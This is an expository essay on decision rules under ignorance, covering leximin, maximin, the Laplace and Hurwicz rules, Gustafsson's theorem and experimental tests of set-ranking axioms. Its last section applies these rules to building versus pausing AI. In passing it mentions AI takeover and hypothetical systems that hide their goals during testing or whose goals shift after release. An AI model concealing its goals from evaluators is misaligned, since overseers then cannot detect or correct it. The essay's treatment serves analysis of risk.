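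This failure is more serious than that of maximin, which only ties the two acts. Leximin for sets does satisfy strict dominance, since an act that is better in every state has a better worst outcome. Adding a thousandth to every outcome of (1, 4, 9) would therefore rank it above (1, 1, 9).

In the table's example, the ranking of {1, 9} and {1, 4, 9} depends on which shared outcome the chooser sets aside. If the chooser sets aside the 1, the choice is between a sure 9 and a set that might give 4 or 9, and the sure 9 is better. If the chooser sets aside the 9 instead, the choice is between a sure 1 and a set that might give 1 or 4, and the second is better. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, use these two arguments to prove that no ranking can satisfy the Gärdenfors principle and also preserve every strict preference when the same outcome is added to both sets.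 Leximin ranks {1, 9} higher, in line with the first argument, while leximax ranks {1, 4, 9} higher, in line with the second.

A defender of leximin for sets can reply that a chooser who knows only the sets can't tell which act dominates. The set {1, 9} might describe (1, 9, 9), which is never worse than (1, 4, 9). But it might equally describe (1, 1, 9), so this reply supports a tie, or no ranking, rather than a preference for {1, 9}.

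Pattanaik and Peleg mention a partial remedy, which is to label each outcome with its act and state so that all outcomes count as different. The lists become (1, 1, 9) and (1, 4, 9), so the second act ranks higher. But with these labels, leximin for sets is the same as leximin with states. Splitting a state adds an outcome to the set, so duplication no longer holds automatically.

### Two axioms that leave only the extremes

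Ben Larbi and colleagues show that, under two axioms, only an act's worst and best outcomes can matter. This extends Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem to choices without states. The first axiom is consistent choice, which Arrow and Hurwicz also assume. The second requires that if every outcome of one act is at least as good as every outcome of another, the first act remains at least as good as the second when the same outcome is added to both.

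The second axiom ties {1, 4, 9} with {1, 9} in two steps:

- Both outcomes in {1, 4} are at least as good as 1. Adding 9 to {1, 4} and {1} makes {1, 4, 9} at least as good as {1, 9}.
- A sure 9 is at least as good as both outcomes in {4, 9}. Adding 1 to {9} and {4, 9} makes {1, 9} at least as good as {1, 4, 9}.

Leximin for sets satisfies consistent choice but violates the other axiom, because it ranks {1, 9} above {1, 4, 9}, contrary to the first step. Maximin satisfies both axioms but violates the Gärdenfors principle, since it ties {4} with {4, 9}. Adding that principle to the two axioms excludes maximin and maximax. It leaves the Hurwicz rules with α strictly between 0 and 1 and others, such as the rule that compares the worst outcomes and breaks ties by the best.

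Even a very limited form of independence, combined with the Gärdenfors principle, makes every set tie with the set of its worst and best outcomes. In *Relative uncertainty aversion and additively representable set rankings*, Bossert and Slinko (2004) require only that adding an outcome to both of two sets not reverse a strict preference between them in two cases. In the first, the sets have the same worst outcome and the new outcome is better than everything in them. In the second, they have the same best outcome and the new one is worse than everything in them. Leximin satisfies the requirement only in the second case.

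Kannai and Peleg proved in 1984 that the Gärdenfors principle leads to a contradiction if adding an outcome may never reverse a strict preference. Their result applies to complete and transitive rankings of sets when there are at least six outcomes. The outcomes can be labeled 1 to 6, from worst to best. As already noted, a set's rank depends only on its best and worst outcomes.

1. Suppose {4} ranks above {2, 5}. Adding 1 makes {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 5}, so {1, 2, 3, 4} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The Gärdenfors principle forbids this, because adding 5 must improve the set.
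2. So {2, 5} is at least as good as {4}, and therefore ranks above {3}. Adding 6 makes {2, 5, 6} at least as good as {3, 6}, so {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} is at least as good as {3, 4, 5, 6}. The principle forbids this too, because adding 2 must make the set worse.

Barberà and colleagues also report a theorem that conflicts with this result. It claims, in part, that the rule comparing worst outcomes first and then best outcomes satisfies the same independence axiom. A counterexample of the kind Ben Larbi and colleagues give shows that it does not. The rule ranks {2, 3} above {1, 9}, but adding the outcome 0 to both sets reverses the ranking, placing {0, 1, 9} above {0, 2, 3}.

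A chooser can keep both the Gärdenfors principle and independence by giving up completeness. One such ranking places a set at least as high as another only if its worst and best outcomes are both at least as good. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021), a later paper with the same main title, notes that a ranking based on worst and best outcomes can satisfy both axioms on every collection of sets. But this ranking can't compare {4} with {2, 5}, and a cautious person would want guidance on that kind of choice.

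### What people choose

In *Min- and Max-induced rankings*, Vrijdags (2013) tested whether people accept these axioms. The two online experiments had 101 and 131 participants, mostly students at Ghent University. Each option was a set of amounts in euros, which participants imagined as a container of 100 tickets. Each ticket carried one of the amounts, but participants didn't know how many tickets carried each amount. They made every choice twice, which let Vrijdags separate stable preferences from mistakes. Ten participants played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

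Three of the choices distinguished between rules that start from the worst outcome, rules that start from the best, and a rule that ranks sets by their average.

| Choice | Worst first | Best first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| {5, 6} or {1, 7} | {5, 6} | {1, 7} | {5, 6} |
| {20, 25} or {21} | {21} | {20, 25} | {20, 25} |
| {3, 29} or {2, 27, 28} | {3, 29} | {3, 29} | {2, 27, 28} |

Vrijdags estimates that 82% of participants had the preferences in the last column, 4% had those in the first column of predictions, and 2% had those in the second. The tests of Pattanaik and Peleg's four axioms gave similarly one-sided results.

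| Axiom | Most common preferences | Estimated share violating the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Gärdenfors principle | {17, 28} over {13, 17, 28}, and {17, 28, 37} over {17, 28} | 3% |
| Neutrality | {10, 15} over {11}, but {24} over {15, 25} | 92% |
| Strong Fishburn monotonicity | {100} over {90, 95}, but {10, 90, 95} over {10, 100} | 94% |
| Extension | {20} over {18, 20}, but {1, 18, 20} over {1, 20} | 98% |

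These figures show that almost everyone violates three of the four axioms in some simple cases. They don't measure how often people violate the axioms in general, because Vrijdags designed most of the choices to provoke violations and, for each axiom, reported only the test that produced the most.

The extension test has the same form as the choice between {1, 9} and {1, 4, 9}, and nearly all the participants preferred the larger set. They may have assumed that each amount was on about the same number of tickets, which gives {1, 18, 20} an average of 13 and {1, 20} an average of 10.5. The instructions gave no basis for this. But the participants also had no reason to think that the two containers held equally many tickets marked 1, and without that assumption it is hard to justify setting aside the 1.

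The violations of neutrality are easier to defend. A sure 24 is almost as good as the better outcome in {15, 25}, while a sure 11 is only slightly better than the worse outcome in {10, 15}. Participants who could see those differences had a reason to use them. Bossert and Slinko's alternative to neutrality allows this kind of moderate caution. With four outcomes labelled 1 to 4 from worst to best, it lets a chooser rank {1, 4} below {3} but above {2}.

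Averaging doesn't explain all the results either. Vrijdags estimates that 46% of participants preferred {3, 4, 35} to {3, 35}, although its average is 14 rather than 19. Vrijdags and Marchant (2015), in *From Uniform Expected Utility to Uniform Rank-Dependent Utility*, followed this up with 193 participants. If people rank sets by average utility, combining two sets with no outcomes in common can't produce a set better than both. Yet an estimated 73% preferred {23, 25, 27, 30} to both {23, 30} and {25, 27}. Vrijdags and Marchant conclude that none of the set-ranking rules characterized so far describes people's choices satisfactorily.

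## Gustafsson's proof that five plausible axioms conflict

Ranking acts by their sets of outcomes guarantees duplication but violates strong dominance. Gustafsson proves that any rule satisfying both must violate at least one of three other axioms that look just as plausible: transitivity, menu independence and *pairwise symmetry*. Pairwise symmetry, a weak form of symmetry, requires two acts to tie if they are the only options and differ only by a swap of outcomes between two states, neither of which the chooser thinks more probable.

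Gustafsson disputes the usual objection to the Laplace rule, that splitting a state can reverse the rule's ranking of two options. In his example, the rule ranks (8, 2) above (1, 7) but (1, 7, 7) above (8, 2, 2). Gustafsson replies that this objection would also count against any other rule that satisfies the other four axioms, because any such rule also depends on how the chooser divides up the states.

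### The proof

Start with two acts and two states.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 2 |

Acts x and y tie by pairwise symmetry. Gustafsson then splits state 2 into two copies and adds a third act, z, whose outcomes differ between the copies.

| Act | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. With only x and y on the menu, states 2a and 2b are copies, so by duplication the two acts still tie.
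2. By menu independence, they also tie when z is available.
3. With only y and z on the menu, swapping the outcomes of states 1 and 2b turns one act into the other. By pairwise symmetry, they tie.
4. By menu independence, y and z also tie when x is available.
5. By transitivity, x ties with z.

So (2, 1, 1) ties with (2, 2, 1). This violates strong dominance, because z is better in state 2a and equally good in the other two states.

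The proof uses only two grades of outcome and never measures the difference between them, so rejecting ordinality, convexity or continuity doesn't avoid the conflict. Gustafsson points out that the proof does assume the chooser could face each of these menus. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* independently derives the same contradiction. It defines preferences between acts regardless of what else is available, so it doesn't need a separate axiom of menu independence.

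Gustafsson argues that pairwise symmetry doesn't assume the Laplace rule, since maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule also rank x and y equally. Someone who assigns probabilities to the states would rank x and y equally only if the two states were equally probable, but acting as if they were in one problem doesn't commit anyone to equal probabilities in every problem.

### Which axiom each rule gives up

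| Axiom given up | Rules | Ranking of x, y and z |
|---|---|---|
| Strong dominance | Maximin, Hurwicz | All three tie |
| Duplication | Leximin, Laplace | y and z tie, and both rank above x |
| Transitivity | Protective criterion | x ties with y, and y with z, but z ranks above x |

Minimax regret, which also ties all three acts, gives up both strong dominance and menu independence.

Gustafsson defends strong dominance by pointing out that an act that is never worse than another and sometimes better has an advantage and no disadvantage. The same reasoning supports strict dominance, so it is hard to accept one and reject the other. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that decisions should respect strong dominance, and presents maximin as one way of choosing among the acts that are not strongly dominated.

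Maximin can't be refined into a rule that respects strong dominance without violating another of the five axioms. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) shows that the finest refinement of maximin under three axioms, including symmetry and duplication, compares worst outcomes and then best outcomes. That rule still ties x with z. The two-step rule that also discards dominated acts excludes x but violates menu independence.

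Nehring gives up menu independence on principle. *A Theory of Rational Choice under Ignorance* (2000) treats a decision as a bargaining game with one player for each extreme distribution in the chooser's set of acceptable probability distributions. Under complete ignorance every distribution is acceptable, and each extreme one gives a single state probability 1, so there is one player for each state. The choice is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives every player the same fraction of the most that player could gain.

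Suppose the chooser in Gustafsson's example can randomize, and gains are measured from the worst available outcome in each state. When only x and y are available, the compromise is an even mixture of them, which has an expected utility of 1.5 in every state. When z is also available, the compromise is an even mixture of y and z, which gives (1.5, 2, 1.5). This is better in state 2a and no worse in the others. Adding z therefore reduces x's weight from one half to zero while y's stays the same, so the rule rejects step 2 of the proof. Duplicating a state is not a problem for the rule, because it only adds a player with the same preferences as an existing one.

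Nehring argues that the best option is a compromise, which need not beat the others in pairwise comparisons, and that a fair compromise depends on which options were available. Binmore would presumably disagree, since he dismisses minimax regret for the same kind of dependence on the available options.

### How splitting a state reverses leximin

Leximin avoids the contradiction because step 1 fails for it. In the running table, splitting state 1 reverses the choice between f and h under both leximin and the Laplace rule.

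| States | f | h | Leximin | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | (1, 4, 9) | (9, 1, 3) | f, because the second-worst outcomes are 4 and 3 | f, because the totals are 14 and 13 |
| State 1 split in two | (1, 1, 4, 9) | (9, 9, 1, 3) | h, because the second-worst outcomes are 1 and 3 | h, because the totals are 15 and 22 |

Leximin is much less sensitive to such splits than the Laplace rule. Splitting a state can't change an act's worst outcome, so if two acts have different worst outcomes, leximin ranks them the same way after the split. In Gustafsson's example against the Laplace rule, leximin ranks (8, 2) above (1, 7) however many copies of either state there are.

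Splitting states can change leximin's ranking of two acts only when the protective criterion ties them. If the protective criterion ranks one act above another, it still does after any split, and leximin always agrees with it. If it ties two acts that differ in some states, then their worst outcomes among those states are equally bad but occur in different states, as with f and h. Splitting the state where f has its 1 gives f more outcomes of 1 and so favours h, while splitting the state where h has its 1 favours f. A chooser can therefore get either ranking from leximin by choosing which state to split.

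Splitting states can reverse the Laplace rule's ranking of two acts whenever each act is better than the other in some state. For instance, the rule ranks h = (9, 1, 3) above k = (4, 4, 4), but splitting state 2 in two gives h a total of 14 and k a total of 16, so the rule then ranks k higher. Leximin ranks k higher under both descriptions.

How much this advantage matters depends on the problem. If outcomes vary continuously, two acts rarely have exactly the same worst outcome. In bets that someone can only win or lose, nearly every act has the same worst outcome, so leximin does little more than count the states in which each act loses.

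### The case for keeping duplication

In a 2017 paper, Binmore gives another reason to keep duplication, besides the arbitrariness of any particular list of states. He objects that equal probabilities make sense only if the chooser is certain that the list will never need revision. He asks how someone could be so certain about the list while knowing nothing about how likely its members are. Physicists looking for a theory of everything have to revise their list as they go along, and he thinks other people facing large and unfamiliar problems are in the same position.

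His objection applies to any method that derives probabilities from the list alone. Leximin doesn't assign probabilities, but the objection also applies to it when worst outcomes are equal, because it then counts states. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* more bluntly calls a decision model ill-defined if a preference can change merely because the chooser considers a new parameter that divides one state into two.

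Duplication, however, covers only splits that leave every act's outcomes unchanged, while the discoveries Binmore has in mind often reveal new outcomes. If heavy rain would flood the holiday cottage but light rain wouldn't, distinguishing them adds a bad outcome to the table, and the choice under maximin may change too.

Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, supports duplication with a theory of belief, arguing that a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance. Someone completely ignorant about whether it will rain has the same degree of belief in rain as in light rain and in heavy rain, provided that each is possible but not certain. Redescribing the possibilities therefore doesn't change the person's degrees of belief.

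Norton's account of belief doesn't settle how to choose. If degrees of belief alone determined the value of bets, the bet on light rain and the bet on any rain would tie. Someone who accepts the account and wants to respect strong dominance therefore has to compare the bets directly, as the protective criterion does.

Gustafsson's theorem doesn't refute Binmore on Binmore's own terms, because the only dominance axiom on Binmore's list of indispensable axioms is strict dominance. Binmore can keep duplication if he is willing to rank x and z equally.

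### Sinn's defence of equal probabilities

Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, argues that a completely ignorant chooser must treat the states as equally probable. The argument uses only ordering and the independence axiom for lotteries, which requires that replacing a prize of known probability with an equally good prize leaves the lottery equally good.

The argument works as follows for f = (1, 4, 9).

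1. Moving the outcomes along by one state gives (9, 1, 4), and doing so again gives (4, 9, 1). A preference among these three acts would show that the chooser thinks some state more plausible than another. A completely ignorant chooser therefore ties them.
2. Consider a lottery that gives the chooser one of the three acts, each with probability ⅓. By independence, this lottery is exactly as good as f.
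3. Whichever state occurs, the lottery gives 1, 4 and 9 with probability ⅓ each.

So f is as good as a lottery with known and equal probabilities.

Sinn introduces the idea with an urn of black and white balls. A player chooses a colour and wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. People usually pay more to play when they know that half the balls are black than when they don't know the proportion. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, suggested letting a coin choose the colour when the proportion is unknown. People typically say that the coin makes no difference to the game's value, even though it makes the probability of winning ½ whatever the urn contains. Sinn concludes that they are mistaken to treat uncertainty as different from risk.

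A maximin chooser can consistently reply that the coin makes a difference. A bet on black loses if all the balls are white, and a bet on white loses if all of them are black, but the coin gives an even chance of winning in both cases. Anyone who replies this way must reject independence, which rules out a mixture of equally good acts being better than either, though Milnor's convexity axiom allows it. Sinn's argument is therefore weak against anyone who values mixing as a hedge.

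The result is different for leximin, because Sinn deliberately avoids assuming continuity. Suppose a chooser compares two lotteries by the probability of an outcome at or below each level of utility, starting from the lowest level, and prefers the lottery with the smaller probability at the first level where they differ. This ranking satisfies ordering and independence, and it is the same as leximin when all states are equally probable. So Sinn's two axioms support both leximin and the Laplace rule, and choosing between the two rules requires a further axiom such as continuity.

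The list of states still matters. Sinn discusses a mistake by the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert about two tosses of a coin. D'Alembert saw no need for a second toss if the first landed heads, so he distinguished three cases: heads, tails then heads, and tails then tails. If these are equally probable, the probability of at least one head is ⅔, but the correct answer is ¾. Sinn says that if d'Alembert saw no reason to think one case more plausible than another, he was right to give each a probability of ⅓. He would have seen a reason if he had drawn a tree diagram with one fork for each toss, which gives the cases probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼.

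Such a tree also avoids Gustafsson's contradiction. If states 2a and 2b are branches of state 2, each has probability ¼ and state 1 keeps its probability of ½. States 1 and 2b then have different probabilities, so pairwise symmetry doesn't tie y with z. The expected utilities are 1.5 for x, 1.5 for y and 1.75 for z, which is consistent with strong dominance. But the chooser now has to pick a tree instead of a list. In the holiday example, dry weather has a probability of ½ if the tree first divides the weather into dry and wet, but ¼ if it first separates heavy rain from everything else and then divides the rest into light rain and dry weather.

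Sinn responds by treating this choice as another uncertainty. In an example from Savage, two balls drawn from an urn are both white, both black, or one of each. Those three states give a mixed pair a probability of ⅓. Distinguishing white-then-black from black-then-white gives four states and a probability of ½. A chooser with no reason to prefer either division gives each a weight of ½, so the probability of a mixed pair becomes 5/12.

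This raises the same problem again, now about which divisions to include. Someone could also divide the possibilities into pairs of the same colour and pairs of different colours, which again gives ½. With three divisions weighted equally, the probability of a mixed pair rises to 4/9, although nobody has learned anything about the urn.

### A privileged list of states

Gustafsson thinks the dependence on states would be harmless if there were a non-arbitrary way to list them. He suggests treating two states as distinct exactly when some *possible* option has different outcomes in them. Two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

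The word "possible" is essential because, if only *available* options counted, there would be no reason to distinguish state 2a from state 2b when choosing between x and y, and leximin would rank the two acts equally. Adding z would separate the states, and leximin would then rank y above x. The ranking of x and y would depend on whether z was available, which would violate menu independence.

Gustafsson admits that counting all possible options causes an explosion in the number of states. For almost any way of splitting a state, some possible act has different outcomes in the two parts. One bet could pay only if more than 3.1 millimetres of rain falls, another only if more than 3.11 millimetres falls, and so on. Leximin needs a finite list of outcomes to sort, and the Laplace rule needs a finite number of states to divide the probability equally among them. Gustafsson doesn't claim to solve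 this problem, but concludes that every plausible rule faces it.

Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, describes a different canonical list of states, in which each state specifies the outcome of every action. With two actions that can each win or lose, there are four states. Each action wins in two of them, so leximin and the Laplace rule both tie the actions. The same happens with any number of actions and outcomes if no combination is ruled out, because each outcome then occurs equally often under every action. If the chooser knows that the second action wins whenever the first does, one state disappears and the second action wins in two of the remaining three, so both rules rank it higher. The rules can therefore rank one action above another only if the chooser knows that some combinations are impossible. This is reasonable, but it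 means the rules give no guidance in many problems where a chooser would want it.

Schipper's list also has a problem, because the set of all acts must include incoherent ones, which assign to a state a consequence that the state's description excludes. This matters for proofs that compare an act with every rearrangement of its outcomes. It doesn't block Gustafsson's proof, because x, y and z can exist together, and his three states are three combinations of their outcomes.

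Giving equal probabilities to outcomes instead of states avoids the need for a list. But Gustafsson points out that x and z have the same possible outcomes, so they would tie, as they do under any rule for ranking sets of outcomes.

### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that any of these repairs is worth making. In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, he argues that all rules for choosing without probabilities are terrible, and he uses the theorem as part of his case.

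His objection to maximin involves a discarded plastic bag in a park. Someone who knows no more about the bag than you do offers you a deal. If the bag contains a red tetrahedron inscribed with the letters "R.H.S." in green ink, you pay a penny. Otherwise you receive a million pounds. Maximin rules out accepting the deal, because the worst outcome of accepting, losing a penny, is worse than refusing.

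Leximin and the protective criterion reject it for the same reason. The Laplace rule accepts it unless the list contains more than 100 million tetrahedron states for every other state. A Hurwicz chooser accepts it if α is above about one in 100 million. A defender of leximin can object that this isn't a case of complete ignorance, because the example relies on our knowledge that such tetrahedra are extremely rare. But even if we replace the tetrahedron with an event about which the chooser knows nothing, it still looks absurd to refuse a possible million to avoid a possible loss of a penny.

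The raven example is an objection to Gustafsson's version of the Laplace rule. After seeing 1,000 ravens, all black, you can choose deal A, which pays £1 if the next raven is black, or deal B, which pays £1 if it isn't. There are more ways for a raven to be non-black than black, and Gustafsson must treat those ways as different states because it is possible to bet on particular colours. If there are ten colours, the Laplace rule gives A an average of 10p and B an average of 90p, so it recommends B.

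The 1,000 black ravens make no difference because the rule starts by treating every sequence of colours as equally probable. Ten of the sequences for 1,001 ravens begin with 1,000 black ones, and those ten remain equally probable after the observations. Schwarz adds that the number of states is probably infinite, so he isn't sure that Gustafsson's proposal is coherent.

Leximin makes the same mistake. Deal A gives 1 in one state and 0 in nine, while B gives 0 in one state and 1 in nine. Their worst outcomes are equal, but the second-worst is 0 for A and 1 for B, so leximin chooses B. Its preference is much weaker than the Laplace rule's, though. Adding a penny to A in every state would give A the better worst outcome and make leximin switch, whereas the Laplace rule wouldn't switch until the bonus exceeded 80p. Maximin, the Hurwicz rules and the protective criterion rank the original deals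 equally, which is less bad but still ignores 1,000 observations.

Schwarz thinks that the Laplace rule does better when combined with the philosopher Roger White's idea that two states have equal probability only if the evidence is neutral between them. A chooser could keep dividing the possibilities until the evidence is neutral between all of them. If the next raven is black in 99 of 100 such states, the Laplace rule chooses A. So does leximin, because A then has one outcome of 0 and B has 99. But this division doesn't help leximin in the park example, where the chance of losing a penny still outweighs a million pounds.

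According to Schwarz, the combined rule no longer guides decisions under ignorance, because it requires the chooser to adopt degrees of belief and then act on them. This objection applies to the Laplace rule in particular. Leximin does not use degrees of belief, although applying it to White's list would also require more information than a completely ignorant chooser has.

Schwarz accepts that the theorem's axioms are open to dispute. He cites Lara Buchak's work on risk aversion as a challenge to strong dominance and Sen's work on politeness as a challenge to menu independence. A polite guest might leave the last apple in a bowl but take it if there were another. Schwarz responds with the case of someone who cares only about immediate pleasure. Such a person has neither reason to violate the axioms but still can't satisfy all five. This answers Sen's challenge but not Nehring's, which is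 that choices can depend on the menu because the chooser has to compromise between states. Someone who cares only about pleasure can face the same need to compromise.

Schwarz's most general objection is that every real chooser has at least vague probabilities. He suggests that we can always assign them because there is no good way to decide without them. But the lack of a good alternative shows at most that a chooser *should* adopt probabilities. It doesn't show that the chooser already has them or which ones to adopt.

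*Taking risks and picking priors* (2020) describes someone who can't avoid that question. A person choosing their first degrees of belief has no earlier probabilities to use in calculating which choice would be best. The essay compares this to choosing the prior probabilities for a statistical model in a research paper, and says that we are quite often in such a situation. Schwarz could reply, usually correctly, that a researcher has background opinions about the subject, but this is harder to say of someone forming their first opinions.

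If Schwarz is right about real choosers, Gustafsson's conflict doesn't arise for them. Someone who gives states 1, 2a and 2b probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼ can maximize expected utility and accept all five axioms, because pairwise symmetry applies only to equally probable states. The Laplace rule would then still hold as advice when the evidence is evenly balanced. Defenders of leximin would have to justify ignoring the chooser's probabilities.

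## The axioms applied to building or pausing AI

The choice between building more powerful AI and pausing is an obvious test for these axioms, because a catastrophe is possible and people disagree widely about its probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

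### Is this complete ignorance?

Some people think that we know more about AI than a completely ignorant chooser would, and others think that we know less.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes seriously cases where people can identify the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He calls this "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight. As an example, he asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Past frequencies can't answer the question, and he sees no basis for a personal degree of belief either. Yet he thinks pure cases are "pretty rare", and that regulators can usually at least place a probability within a band, such as 1% to 5%.

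Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, does give probabilities for an AI takeover. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk within the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in charge and a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as one trying to stop the US military.

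A chooser who accepts these figures is not completely ignorant, but the figures are rough. "More like 10% than 1%" leaves a range, and "significantly more than 10%" sets no upper limit. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) represent such beliefs by a set of probability distributions. One option is at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution in the set.

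Suppose building AI gives 3 if it turns out safe and 0 if it doesn't, while pausing gives 2 either way. If the probability that AI is unsafe is q, building has an expected value of 3(1 − q), which is more than 2 when q is below one third.

| Possible probabilities of failure | Better option |
|---|---|
| 5% to 25% | Build |
| 40% to 70% | Pause |
| 10% to 50% | No ranking |
| 0% to 100% | No ranking |

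A chooser can therefore sometimes decide without a precise probability. Sunstein makes the same point about money. If a use of AI costs $500 million and its benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake whatever the exact benefits are. But if both costs and benefits could be anything from zero to $900 billion or far more, this method gives no answer.

The bottom row of the table is for complete ignorance, which Gajdos and Kandil represent as the set of all distributions. One option then ranks above another only if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. This rule satisfies strong dominance but violates ordering, because it leaves most pairs of options unranked.

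Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that this is our real position when we try to do good impartially, counting everyone affected however distant they are. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three steps:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
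2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding is that coarse, because we are unaware of many possible consequences and can describe others only vaguely.

The conclusion covers every pair of actions, so it implies that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer pausing AI to continuing, or the reverse. A common reply is that we have to choose something. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason for either choice.

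DiGiovanni thinks that, besides lacking probabilities, we are unsure how good or bad a future ruled by AI would be compared with the alternatives, once we count everyone in the cosmos. If so, we can't fill in the entries of a decision table, and none of the axioms can help.

But DiGiovanni applies the argument only to very far-reaching values. Other values, such as honesty or compassion, can still guide a choice. The axioms are therefore most useful to someone who distrusts every stated probability but can rank the outcomes. A regulator trying to prevent a permanent catastrophe in the next few decades might be in that position.

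### Comparing worst cases

*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, an August 2026 reply to DiGiovanni on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends maximin, which compares the worst case of each option and chooses the less bad one. The post describes DiGiovanni's test as requiring an option to do better in every scenario, which is accurate only if the chooser can't rule out any probabilities. For probabilities in the band from 5% to 25%, building is better overall even though it does worse in one of the two states.

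The post then applies its own rule to the choice about AI. If development continues, the worst case is that companies build and deploy a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) before anyone notices. If development pauses, the worst case is that reckless developers ignore the pause and build misaligned systems anyway, and responsible developers release everything they have built up as soon as it ends, with little time for care. The post treats the two worst cases as equally bad, so maximin ranks the two options equally.

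This tie differs from DiGiovanni's lack of a ranking. If every outcome of building improved slightly, maximin would rank building first, while a chooser who can't rule out any probabilities would still have no ranking.

The post discusses how far practical measures could improve each worst case. Developers could test, monitor and release systems in stages while they build, or they could write safety rules and international agreements during a pause. This is sensible advice, but it changes the options instead of ranking the original ones, because "build with staged release" is a new act with its own outcomes. The post also suggests that the effort behind each improvement can help decide between options that remain equally bad. None of the axioms supports this, because effort matters only if it changes the outcomes.

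The usual case for maximin also has a gap when the options tie. Sunstein takes from Rawls the idea that maximin makes sense when the chooser has no probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and finds the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. That reasoning assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome, which a pause does not do if it can also end in catastrophe.

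To go further, the chooser has to know whether building and pausing lead to catastrophe in the same state or in different states. Two small tables show why, with outcomes scored from 0 (a permanent catastrophe) to 3 (a good future without delay). The scores illustrate the axioms and are not estimates of how good or how likely the real outcomes are.

### When neither option prevents the catastrophe

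*Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In this table, alignment methods may already work, may need more time, or may be impossible to develop before someone builds a dangerous system.

| | Alignment works now | Alignment needs time | Nothing works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Maximin ranks building and pausing equally because each has a worst outcome of 0, as in the forum post. But both options give 0 in the state where nothing works, so separability lets the chooser ignore that state. In the other two states, building has a worst outcome of 0 and pausing always gives 2. Leximin and the protective criterion therefore rank pausing above building.

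Splitting states can't reverse this ranking, because leximin agrees with every strict ranking under the protective criterion, which satisfies duplication. The Laplace rule also ranks pausing above building at first, by a total of 4 to 3. But if the state where alignment works now is split into three, pausing totals 8 and building totals 9, so the Laplace rule ranks building higher.

Leximin's preference for pausing comes from the axioms on its list other than separability, which make the difference between 0 and 2 count for more than the difference between 2 and 3. Separability alone doesn't favour pausing. An expected utility maximizer also ignores the state where nothing works, but builds if alignment is more than twice as likely to work now as to need time.

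Maximin's tie between building and pausing AI depends on including the state where nothing works. If the chooser decides that this state is impossible, maximin favors pausing, although nothing has changed in the states where the choice matters. One can nearly always imagine a catastrophe that nobody can prevent, and a chooser who keeps such states on the list cannot use maximin to decide between building and pausing.

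The Hurwicz rule does give advice. Both options have a worst outcome of 0 and building has the better best outcome (3 against 2), so every version with α above 0 chooses building. Sunstein proposes a similar rule, which is to take the option with the much better upside if the downsides are about equally bad. This also favours building if 3 is much better than 2. But both rules give a poor reason to build, because they ignore the state where alignment needs time, in which building leads to catastrophe and pausing leads to a good future.

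### When each option risks its own catastrophe

A pause could also cause a catastrophe that building would have avoided. Amodei fears that authoritarian states will build AI first, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. In the next table, alignment already works in the state where rivals exploit a pause, so building goes well there.

| | Rivals exploit a pause | Alignment needs time |
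|---|---|---|
| Build | 3 | 0 |
| Pause | 0 | 2 |

Leximin chooses building, because the worst outcomes are equal and 3 is better than 2. Now suppose that someone distinguishes two ways in which alignment could fail. An AI system might hide its goals during testing, or its goals might change after release. If building leads to catastrophe in both cases and a pause would allow time to solve both problems, the table becomes:

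| | Rivals exploit a pause | AI hides its goals | AI's goals change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Leximin now chooses pausing, because building has two outcomes of 0 and pausing has one.

| Rule | Original table | Alignment failure split in two |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Tie | Tie |
| Protective criterion | Tie | Tie |
| Leximin | Build | Pause |
| Laplace | Build, 3 to 2 | Pause, 4 to 3 |
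| Hurwicz, α > 0 | Build | Build |
| Minimax regret | Build | Build |

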